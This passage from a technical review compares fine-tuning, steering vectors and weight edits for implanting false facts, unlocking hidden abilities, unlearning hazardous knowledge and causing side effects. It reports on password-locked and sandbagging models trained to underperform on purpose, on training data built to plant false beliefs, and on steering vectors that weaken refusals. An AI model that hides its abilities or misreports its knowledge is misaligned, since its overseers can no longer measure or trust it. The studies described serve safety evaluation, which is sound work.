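Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation changes the steps themselves. Their method failed for R1-Distill and could have failed for the ORZ models too, so the high recovery for ORZ is evidence that the base models already had much of the reasoning ability they needed.

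Sinii and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their vectors, but their argument relies on a "working assumption" that a steering vector can amplify features but can't create them. Their results don't test this assumption. All 131,072 numbers were trained by gradient descent to maximise correct answers, and a shift at one layer can make later blocks combine features that the base model never used together. The claim is true by definition if any behaviour a trained vector can produce counts as an existing ability.

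The vectors trained by reinforcement learning also make it less clear that training teaches a model "when" to take each reasoning step. The hybrid needs good timing because each of its vectors pushes towards one kind of step, and checking a result at the wrong moment is useless. The reinforcement-learning vectors are present at every token and contain no timing information, yet they account for most of the gain from full training. In those models, the frozen weights must already determine which step comes next once the activations have shifted. This supports the idea that the base model can reason, but it suggests that training can work by changing a general tendency, without a separate mechanism for timing.

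A base model can represent the information that a behaviour depends on without having any circuit that acts on it, as the backtracking result illustrates. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, training seems to have added that circuit. This is more than "learning when" to backtrack but less than learning to backtrack from scratch, because the base model already represented the relevant information.

These reasoning experiments all use models with at most 32 billion weights, and nearly all measure success in mathematics, where the base model's training data already includes many worked solutions. They don't show whether longer reinforcement learning would produce abilities that no vector could bring out of the base model, or test whether an activation edit can supply facts the model never learned.

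## Can each method add knowledge, unlock abilities or remove them?

When a model gives a new answer after an intervention, the intervention may have added the knowledge or only led the model to use knowledge it already contained. Likewise, a model that stops giving an answer may still contain the knowledge. Experiments that separate these cases use facts the model can't have learned beforehand, or abilities that the researchers themselves hid in the model.

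### Implanting a false fact

False facts are a good test of whether a method can add knowledge, because ordinary training data doesn't contain them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025, a date after the model's training data ends. Others contradicted basic science, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

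The researchers compared prompting, direct weight editing and fine-tuning. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method related to ROME that changes stored associations, such as the one between baking a cake and 350°F. For fine-tuning, they used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, and the target model trains on them as it did on its original text. For each fact, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

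Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, or how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it in its activations like a true statement. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, all without mentioning the baking temperature in the requests.

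Prompting and SDF did well on such tasks, except with the least plausible facts. AlphaEdit did poorly. It links one subject to one object at a time, so the researchers had to break each story into single-sentence claims. A short claim such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but with a longer claim, the representation that AlphaEdit edits is noisier. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

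Prompted models often gave up a false fact when challenged, but SDF models usually kept it. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Some SDF models tried to persuade the second model. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, at least up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself.

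The activations were harder to interpret. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained here on activations to separate true statements from false ones. A standard probe labelled most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false, whether the implanted facts came from a prompt or from SDF. It therefore did not detect the difference between the two methods that appeared as soon as someone challenged the model. A stricter test used 20 false and 20 true implanted facts in a smaller model, and 20 facts that had not been implanted. The probe was trained on all but one of these facts and then classified the one left out. It labelled most of the false facts as false, but it labelled as true all of the false SDF facts about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

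A model may believe implanted facts even if a probe can tell them from real ones. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and they suspect that the probe partly relied on this difference.

SDF was least reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. SDF tended to implant a false answer more deeply when the original model had given that answer a higher probability. This probability predicted the depth fairly well, with $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures.

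The variety of the documents also mattered. With 40,000 documents in each case, a model trained on simple paraphrases of the story answered direct questions roughly as well as one trained on varied documents, but was much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. Direct questions are therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned a fact's consequences along with the fact itself.

### Facts that stay in the prompt

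SDF needs a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, then tested it on facts it hadn't been trained on.

The original model often goes along with a false fact in its prompt, but it almost always cites the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger therefore count an answer as belief only if the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, this belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the belief rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets.

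When asked about consequences or rough estimates, the model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained with SDF on that one fact. It cited the prompt more often in practical tasks such as debugging code, and it gave in more easily when a user pushed back. It did poorly on every test with facts about events after its training data ends, although these were among the easiest for ordinary SDF to implant. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the model has no earlier knowledge of these events and so attributes the facts to the prompt.

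They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the fact without citing it. This raised the belief rate on most tests, but they acknowledge that the training may only have taught the model not to mention its source. To check, they translated the model's intermediate activations into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared much less often than when the original model processed the same facts. This is some evidence that the model wasn't internally representing the facts as false, although it could represent doubt in ways the word list misses.

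This method fine-tunes the model's weights so that it treats facts in its prompt as its own knowledge, but the facts themselves stay in the prompt. When a false fact wasn't in the prompt, the fine-tuned model asserted it no more often than the original model did, at the learning rate that Sutradhar and Roger chose.

### Can one constant direction hold a fact?

None of these experiments uses a steering vector to add a fact. A single constant direction is arguably poorly suited to this, but that has not been measured.

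If we ignore normalisation, adding a constant vector near the end of a model changes the difference between two tokens' scores by the same amount in every context. Suppose a model scores "350" 3 points higher than "450" in recipes for both cake and roast potatoes. A shift of 5 points towards "450" puts it 2 points ahead for cake, as intended, but also for potatoes. A rank-one weight update can avoid this because its shift can be large for cake and near zero for potatoes.

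A vector of 4,096 numbers could easily encode a sentence, but it is difficult for the frozen weights to turn that one shift into the right change for oven code, bakery safety rules and a maintenance budget without changing anything else. Mazzawi and colleagues' edits in Section 2 had a similar problem with capital cities.

The argument is weaker for a vector added early in the model, because the same shift can affect later blocks differently in different contexts. So it doesn't rule out implanting a fact with a trained vector, but it is a reason to expect side effects on neighbouring facts.

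One SDF experiment bears on this indirectly. Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-1 LoRA did much worse than their usual rank-64 LoRA after one pass through the documents, but implanted the facts well after ten. A very small update can evidently add a fact, given enough training. But a rank-1 LoRA's effect depends on its input, and it usually has a different direction for each matrix it adapts, so we can infer little from its success about a single constant vector.

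### Unlocking an ability that the model already has

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical inputs for a task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. For example, it may ask the model to translate French as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

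To study the gap, researchers trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover it without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have changed whether the model used an ability it already had. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

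Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, even when a different password had locked them. But the quality of the demonstrations limited recovery. Models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed that model but didn't regain their full performance. When good demonstrations weren't available but the researchers could judge answers, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability, as long as the model was first trained on demonstrations that weren't too poor.

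These were small models that nobody had built to resist recovery. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One team trained models to hide abilities and another tried to expose them. Prompting was an unreliable way to do so. Some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, improved ordinary models more than they improved one of the models hiding abilities.

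Taylor and colleagues also changed the weights without training, by adding random noise that they hoped would disrupt whatever made the model underperform. They divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were hiding abilities and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't. Because the ratio uses the best result from several noise levels, it can exceed 1 by chance even if the noise does nothing useful.

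Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the same task recovered performance in every model that had been hiding it, but the size of the improvement did not reliably show how much a model had hidden. On a computer-security task, one model improved by about 35 percentage points after this training, but by only 13 points when it received the password. An ordinary model that was hiding nothing gained 10 points on a set of science questions. Even one demonstration can apparently improve performance in ways other than recovering what was hidden, perhaps by showing the model how to approach the task.

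Greenblatt and colleagues found that recovery spread from one task to others, though Taylor and colleagues found an exception. Their model that hid its abilities on several tasks regained most of them after training on just one, but the model that hid only its computer-security ability didn't regain it after training on other tasks. So a developer who can't provide a correct demonstration for a task can't rely on training on other tasks to recover the ability.

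Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most tasks got worse. Taylor and colleagues note that this method had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025), and that some of those studies used training data closer to the tasks being tested. Their result suggests that refusing a request and quietly answering it badly can depend on different parts of a model's computation. If so, abliteration would remove refusals but might not restore an ability that a model hides by underperforming.

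In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, recovered some withheld answers from models that resisted single prompts. It recovered few from a model trained to withstand fine-tuning.

Neither Taylor and colleagues nor Finke and colleagues test activation steering. The closest evidence is that steering recovered reasoning in some base models, but those models had not been trained to hide it.

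### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has particular knowledge, such as private data or expert information about dangerous viruses, while keeping the rest. One run-time method sets the relevant SAE features to large negative values whenever they become active. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) point out in *CRISP* that this leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the hook.

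Their own method uses an SAE to guide fine-tuning. They first find features that are active more often and more strongly on the target texts than on harmless texts about related subjects. They then train a LoRA to minimise

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{unlearn}} + \beta L_{\text{retain}} + \gamma L_{\text{coherence}}$$

The first term is mainly the average strength of the chosen features on the target texts. The second is the squared distance between the new and original activations on the harmless texts. The third is the same distance measured on a few sentences about the target subject, to keep the model's writing fluent. CRISP belongs with LoRA in the table of methods, not with SAE edits at run time, because it uses the SAE to determine what to suppress but makes the change by gradient descent. Unlike a clamp that acts wherever a feature is active, the LoRA can learn to suppress the feature only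 in dangerous contexts.

Ashuach and colleagues compare CRISP with two other fine-tuning methods. RMU trains the model so that its activations on the target texts point in a fixed random direction. ELM trains it to make predictions about the target subject like those it makes about a harmless one. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in the biosecurity tests, first on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, and then on ordinary biology questions.

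| | Hazardous questions (lower is better) | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency on the subject (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP lowers the hazardous score the most and does the least damage elsewhere, though it makes the model's writing on the subject noticeably less fluent. On Gemma-2-2B, however, ELM and RMU lowered the hazardous score slightly further, to 27.8% each compared with 29.7% for CRISP, but they lost more accuracy on ordinary biology. CRISP's advantage was smaller for cybersecurity, partly because the original Llama answered only 41.0% of those questions correctly, so there was less to remove.

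Ashuach and colleagues also combine their measures into one overall score, but it is a poor guide to whether unlearning was worthwhile. In the biosecurity test, the unchanged Llama scores 56.6, higher than after RMU (52.5) or ELM (33.9), because it keeps all its other abilities. In the cybersecurity test, the unchanged Gemma scores higher than it does after any of the three methods.

The comparison shows that using SAE features to choose what to suppress can do less damage than changing entire activations, although CRISP also differs from the other methods in its training objective. The comparison doesn't include SAE edits at run time, so it can't show whether they reduce the hazardous score as much.

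### Has the knowledge gone, or has the model stopped using it?

A model that scores near 25% no longer exhibits the knowledge but may still have it. A password-locked model trained to guess on these questions would get the same score. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which unlearning hid knowledge that other methods could still recover.

CRISP's objective rewards low values for a chosen set of features, and training can lower those values either by removing the information or by making the model represent it along other directions. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that the information may remain in the model, but they don't test whether someone could extract it.

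Replacing a fact with a false one doesn't necessarily remove the original either. Sutradhar and Roger mention that researchers have used SDF to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. But the model that learned the inverse cube law could still recognise it as false in one test, so the correct law, or enough physics to work it out, was still in the weights.

One way to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or is only failing to show it is to fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the knowledge comes back. If it returns after a few examples, it was probably still there. A cleaner test is to train the model on one set of facts, then ask it about a second set that can't be inferred from the first. The training can't have taught the second set, so any improvement beyond better guessing or formatting must come from knowledge the model still had. Greenblatt and colleagues'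 finding that one demonstration can restore a general ability relies on the same reasoning.

Researchers can also train a probe to read the missing information from the activations. But as Slocum and colleagues found, a probe may succeed by using an incidental difference between the examples. It may also find information that the rest of the model doesn't use.

If such a test recovers the knowledge, the intervention only suppressed it, but a failed test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because another attempt might recover it. Finke and colleagues' most resistant model gave almost none of the withheld answers, but it often wrote them correctly in its private reasoning. Without access to that reasoning, someone could easily have concluded that the model didn't know them.

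The alternative is to remove the relevant documents before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that this filtering gives models with public weights safeguards that resist tampering. This is probably because brief fine-tuning can restore suppressed knowledge, whereas a filtered model has to learn the missing material from scratch. A filtered model of the same size would also be a useful control for unlearning experiments. If an "unlearned" model relearns a subject much faster than the filtered one, it probably retained some of the original knowledge.

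Filtering has to happen before a model is trained, so it can't correct an existing one. It also can't stop someone from putting the missing information in the prompt, and Slocum and colleagues' results show that models readily use facts supplied there.

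## What else changes when activations are steered?

Researchers have often checked steered models for side effects with a general-knowledge test and found little change. The 2024 paper on BiPO, for example, reported that its steering vectors barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Such tests can miss side effects, though, because a model can still choose the right answers while behaving very differently in conversation.

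Cho and colleagues varied the strength of their SAE edit for refusals in Gemma-2-2B and also measured how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Strength (1 = computed value) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.37% | 52.21% |
| 0.5 | 54.64% | 9.47% | 52.31% |
| 1 | 60.36% | 21.89% | 52.00% |
| 1.5 | 60.36% | 36.69% | 51.37% |
| 2 | 7.50% | 6.51% | 49.89% |

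At the computed strength, the model lost 0.2 points on MMLU but refused nine times as many harmless requests. Cho and colleagues say the edit improves safety without indiscriminate refusal, which is hard to reconcile with that increase. At twice that strength, the output breaks down, yet the MMLU score fell by only 2.3 points.

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer three models to hallucinate less, show less bias or answer harmful requests, and looked for side effects with 17 datasets. They summarised the side effects as the root-mean-square change in score on datasets that didn't measure the target. For reasoning questions, this change stayed below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in moral and political judgements and in social behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring particular brands and prolonging the conversation. In the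 worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Reasoning tests are a popular check for damage, but steering seems to affect reasoning very little.

### How 67 behaviours affect one another

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account of these effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, empathy, giving examples and strictness in refusing, and built a difference-of-means vector for each one in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They then steered with each remaining vector and scored the output on all 67 behaviours.

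For each vector, the researchers first found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed fluent. They then generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at five strengths within this range, and another language model rated every answer, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The prompts included coding problems, complaints from upset users, story requests and borderline safety questions, because a side effect can appear only if the prompt allows it.

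If $s_{jp}(\alpha)$ is the score for behaviour $j$ on prompt $p$ when vector $i$ has strength $\alpha$, the best-fitting straight line has slope

$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s_{jp}(\alpha)}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

where the sums run over all 20 answers. The average slope over the 96 prompts, $M_{ij}$, is one entry in what Ong and colleagues call the cross-effect matrix. Multiplying it by the width of the range gives a change in score. For example, if the score rises from 2.0 to 2.4 in equal steps as the strength goes from −2 to 2, the slope is 0.1 and the change is 0.4. This covers the whole range from full negative to full positive steering, so going from no steering to full strength accounts for about half of it.

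After correction for the thousands of pairs tested, 33% to 50% showed a statistically significant effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides the one it targeted. The median significant change was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the largest on the smallest model exceeded one point. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain policies more clearly also raised its score for taking initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control test, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

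Ong and colleagues found that most of this variation follows one pattern. Giving each vector one number and each measured behaviour one number, then multiplying the two, reproduces about 64% of the variance in the matrix. The pattern runs from vectors that add initiative, examples and step-by-step help to vectors that make answers short and punchy. Answer length alone accounts for at most 19% of the variance. The judge's scoring habits alone don't explain the pattern either, because the largest pattern in scores for unsteered text accounts for no more than 10% of the variance.

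A developer could therefore guess many side effects by checking whether a vector makes the model say more or less. This wouldn't be enough for safety, because on the two Gemma models most side effects on safety behaviours don't follow the main pattern. On Qwen, a much larger share do.

All of these scores are based on a language model's ratings. A second model's ratings agreed closely with the first's on the answers it re-rated (rank correlation 0.93), but there is less support from human ratings. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the first model's scores, and agreement met the standard set in advance for only four. The ratings are better evidence that side effects are common than of the exact size of any one effect.

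### Why the angle between two vectors is a poor guide

The usual shortcut for predicting side effects is to compare the directions of the steering vectors. Steering one behaviour should increase another if their vectors have a high cosine similarity, and should have no effect on the other if the vectors are at right angles.

However, steering one trait can affect a second trait differently from how steering the second affects the first, while their cosine similarity is the same either way. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Across the three models, 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways had effects of opposite sign (39, 95 and 53 pairs). Nearly all of these pairs passed further statistical tests. Any measure that gives the same answer for both directions must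 get at least one sign wrong for each of these pairs.

Opposite signs are possible because the direction that produces a behaviour needn't be the direction that reveals it. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the steering vectors for two behaviours, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the directions along which one would measure them. In a made-up case with two dimensions,

$$v_A = (1, 0), \quad v_B = (0, 1), \quad r_A = (1, -0.5), \quad r_B = (0.5, 1)$$

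Adding $v_A$ raises behaviour A by $r_A \cdot v_A = 1$, and adding $v_B$ raises behaviour B by $r_B \cdot v_B = 1$. Steering towards A also raises B by 0.5, since $r_B \cdot v_A = 0.5$, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5, since $r_A \cdot v_B = -0.5$. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero, which would wrongly suggest that steering towards one behaviour has no effect on the other.

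In the real models, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours held out of the fit. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, though which version was best depended on the model. Pairs with opposite signs can't fully explain these low figures, because most pairs with effects both ways have matching signs. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how sensitive a behaviour is to steering in general. Which behaviour was measured alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, compared with 5% to 15% for which vector was used.

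### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' alternative is to estimate what a vector becomes a few layers later and compare that with a separate measuring direction for each behaviour. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model and recorded the activations at the layer where they would add the vector and at another four or five layers later. They used these to fit two things by linear regression: a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and a probe $r_j$ that predicts the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from the later activation. The forecast is

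$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

Since $v_i$ and $r_j$ have different roles, the forecast effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ can have the opposite sign to that of steering $j$ on $i$. The forecast also covers effects on behaviours that have no working steering vector, because it needs only a probe for them.

The method was tested on behaviours that probes could recognise reliably, using vectors or behaviours whose side effects were left out of the fit. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity alone was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on its own top tenth of cases, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant on any of the models.

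The advantage is clearer for ranking. The forecast's average rank correlation with the measurements, taken over a whole profile of side effects, was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. A perfect method would reach about 0.8 to 0.9 because the measurements are noisy, so most of the ordering remains unpredicted. When Ong and colleagues replaced $Wv_i$ with the activation shift that steering produced, the results improved noticeably on only one model, which suggests that the probes limit the forecast more than the matrix $W$ does.

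As an early warning, the method misses too much to replace testing. It found only about a fifth of the largest tenth of effects, though when it ranked one of these in the top tenth of its predictions, it got the sign right at least 90% of the time. A list of the behaviours that react most to steering in general was better at finding large effects, but making one requires many steering experiments on the same model, while the forecast requires none. A developer with a new vector could use the forecast to choose what to test first, but should still test behaviours known to be sensitive even if the forecast doesn't flag them.

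### More of the concept, less of everything else

Ong and colleagues deliberately kept steering within the range where text remains fluent. Outside that range, steering also damages the text. A judge who reads the output can't easily distinguish this damage from a failure to steer, because a garbled restaurant review isn't clearly positive.

Xu and colleagues therefore measure the two effects from probabilities. For each request $q$ they take a matched pair of answers, $A_p$ with the target concept and $A_n$ with its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same restaurant. Preference is how strongly the model favours one over the other:

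$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}$$

Utility is meant to capture whether the model can still do the task at all. It uses the total probability of the two answers, $U = P(A_p \mid q) + P(A_n \mid q)$:

$$\text{utility} = \log\frac{U}{1 - U}$$

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.06 before steering, and 0.03 and 0.01 after. Preference rises from −1.10 to 1.10, so the model now favours the target concept. Utility falls from −2.44 to −3.18 because the combined probability of the two answers has halved, from 0.08 to 0.04.

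Under this definition, any answer other than those two counts as a failure, even a good one in different words. A vector that made the model write longer but equally good reviews would lower measured utility. Utility is therefore better for comparing edits on the same pairs of answers than for measuring general text quality.

As Section 2 noted, steering vectors, LoRAs and local weight updates (here, updates to one MLP output matrix) gave similar curves, with preference levelling off and utility falling as the strength $m$ grew. Xu and colleagues fit these curves with

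$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta' D(m) + b'$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how well the edit lines up with the concept, and $D(m)$ represents how well the later layers can still process the activation. $D(m)$ is close to 1 for small edits and decreases towards 0 for large ones. In this model, the edit affects preference through both $\alpha m$ and $D(m)$, but it affects utility only through $D(m)$. The fit usually had an $R^2$ above 0.95. This is weaker evidence for the model than it would otherwise be, because the measured curves are smooth and $D(m)$ has six adjustable constants, three for positive strengths and three for negative ones.

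The three methods therefore share the trade-off, but some sacrifice more than others for the same effect. The table gives scores on ten *AxBench* concepts. Each score combines concept, relevance and fluency as before, with a maximum of 2. All the trained methods in the table used ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.50 | 0.47 |
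| Local weight update | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Trained steering vector | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Difference of means | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The steering vector did best on Qwen and LoRA did best on Gemma, so neither activations nor weights are always the better place for an edit. The training objective also had a large effect. Xu and colleagues tried a loss that keeps both answers in a pair likely and stops widening the gap between them once it is big enough. This raised the steering vector's score to 1.65 on both models and also improved the weight updates and LoRAs. Some of the loss in text quality can evidently be avoided with a better training objective, but this doesn't help a steering vector computed as a difference of means, because that vector isn't trained.

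### When a harmless vector weakens refusals

An unnoticed side effect could matter most for safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might add for ordinary reasons. One makes a model more willing to answer, and the other makes it write in JSON, a standard data format. They built both vectors from harmless requests, then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests with no attempt to trick them.

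With the compliance vector, the share of harmful requests to which Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers rose from 2% to 38.5%, while its refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to zero. With the JSON vector, Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 11.5%, while its share of valid JSON outputs rose from 61% to 74%. Deliberate attacks also succeeded more often against the steered models.

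Xiong and colleagues made the "benign" compliance vector by comparing refusals of harmless requests with willing answers to them, then steered the model away from refusal. It is unsurprising that this also affected harmful requests. The JSON vector is better evidence that steering can change refusal unintentionally, because nothing in its construction concerns refusal.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of behaviours in six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Without an attack, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. Exceptions included a vector for self-awareness, which raised the rate from 4% to 42% in the 14-billion-weight Qwen. With simple attacks added, the changes ranged from an increase of 57 points to a decrease of 50. Vectors for flattery and openness generally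 made models less safe. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights reduced harmful answers but also made Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

Most of these vectors were not meant to cause harm, so these effects differ from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Their cause is still disputed. Li and colleagues propose that they arise because the vectors overlap with the refusal direction. In one of their tests, a vector's cosine similarity to that direction explained at least 85% of the variance in safety effects on five of the six models, but almost none on the smallest.

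If the overlap were the main cause, removing it should remove most of the effect. Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction and steered with what was left. On the five larger models, the average change in harmful answers shrank by only 15% to 25%. They suggest, plausibly, that refusal depends on more than one direction or that later layers rebuild the missing component. Another possibility is that vectors pointing away from refusal tend to share some other property, which causes most of the change.

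Ong and colleagues also found that similarity to the refusal direction was not a useful predictor. Its correlation with the measured change in refusal was between 0.01 and 0.24 in checks on Gemma-3-4B. Different tests may explain the conflict between the two studies. Li and colleagues' strongest result comes from tests with an attack, while Ong and colleagues scored strictness on ordinary prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. A vector might not change strictness on ordinary prompts but still make a model easier to attack. In either case, a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction doesn't mean a vector is safe.

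To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the steered and original models at each token of the answer, and found the largest differences in the first few. A model that begins with an agreeable phrase or an opening bracket is then likely to continue in the same way instead of refusing. This explanation fits the JSON result, since valid JSON can't begin with an apology. The KL measurements alone don't establish it, because a model's word choice is least constrained at the start of an answer, so many kinds of edit might have their largest effect there.

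The second piece of evidence is that steering moved the activations of about 60% of harmful requests across a boundary into the region of harmless ones. That boundary was drawn on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the activations. t-SNE keeps neighbours together but distorts distances, so the percentage is weak evidence of how far the activations moved in the model itself.

Two precautions reduce the side effects without removing them. Siu and colleagues normally reject any vector that changes the model's predictions on ordinary requests too much, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, side effects more than doubled in many cases. The second precaution, conditional steering, adds the vector only when the prompt resembles the kind the vector is meant for. This often kept the intended effect with fewer side effects, but it worked poorly for bias, probably because prompts about bias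 resemble ordinary requests and the vector switched on too often. It also caused side effects that developers would not normally test for. When the researchers used it to stop Llama-3.1-8B from contradicting the text it was given, the model began to answer some harmful requests and agreed more often with offensive statements about groups of people.

Adding safety examples when building the vector may also help. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues reported that this reduced harmful answers and kept most of the benefit.

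### Side effects of SAE edits

An SAE edit can have all of these effects too, because it also adds a direction to the residual stream. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering along SAE feature directions weakened refusals, even though no one had chosen the features for that purpose. But an SAE also provides a labelled list of other features, which might help show what else an edit has changed.

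Suppose an edit shifts the stream by $\delta\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the chosen feature. If someone ran the encoder again afterwards, another feature $j$ would have the strength

$$f_j = \max\big(0,\; w_j \cdot h + c_j + \delta\,(w_j \cdot d_i)\big)$$

The directions in so large a dictionary overlap, so $w_j \cdot d_i$ is seldom exactly zero. Even a small edit then changes the strength of feature $j$ if it is already active, but if it is inactive, it may take a large edit to activate it. For example, if $w_j \cdot h + c_j = -2$ and $w_j \cdot d_i = 0.05$, an edit of size 10 raises the sum to −1.5 and leaves the feature at zero, but an edit of size 100 raises it to 3 and activates the feature. A strong clamp can therefore activate neighbouring features that a test at lower strength would miss.

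Effects on the information in the reconstruction error are harder to check. The standard edit keeps the error, but the shift can still interfere with the information in it. If the error encodes a concept whose direction overlaps with $d_i$, the edit changes how strongly later layers detect that concept. This change may not show up in any dictionary feature, so the edit can have side effects even when the list of affected features shows none.

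Adding the decoder's constant vector $b$, which cancels out of the standard edit, can also have side effects. When Cho and colleagues added it with a feature at one layer, the model followed the required answer format better. Adding it at many layers disrupted the model because the constants accumulated.

The overlaps $w_j \cdot d_i$ give a quick forecast of side effects because one can compute them from the SAE without running the model, but they describe only the edited layer. Ong and colleagues tested a similar shortcut for ordinary vectors, which compares each vector directly with the probes and leaves out the matrix $W$. It did worse than their full method in all six comparisons. The full method should also work for constant SAE edits, with $d_i$ in place of $v_i$, but they tested it only on difference-of-means vectors. A clamp's size varies from token to token, so applying the method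 to clamps would also require an estimate of how active the feature normally is.

### More precise, or only weaker?

People often expect SAE edits to have fewer side effects because each feature has a narrow meaning. Cho and colleagues offer the most direct comparison with fine-tuning. They count the answers that an intervention changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and define the side-effect ratio as the share of these changes that go from right to wrong. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B on MMLU, where the unedited model scores 52.21%. The counts and ratios are averages over several runs, so the ratios don't always match the counts exactly.

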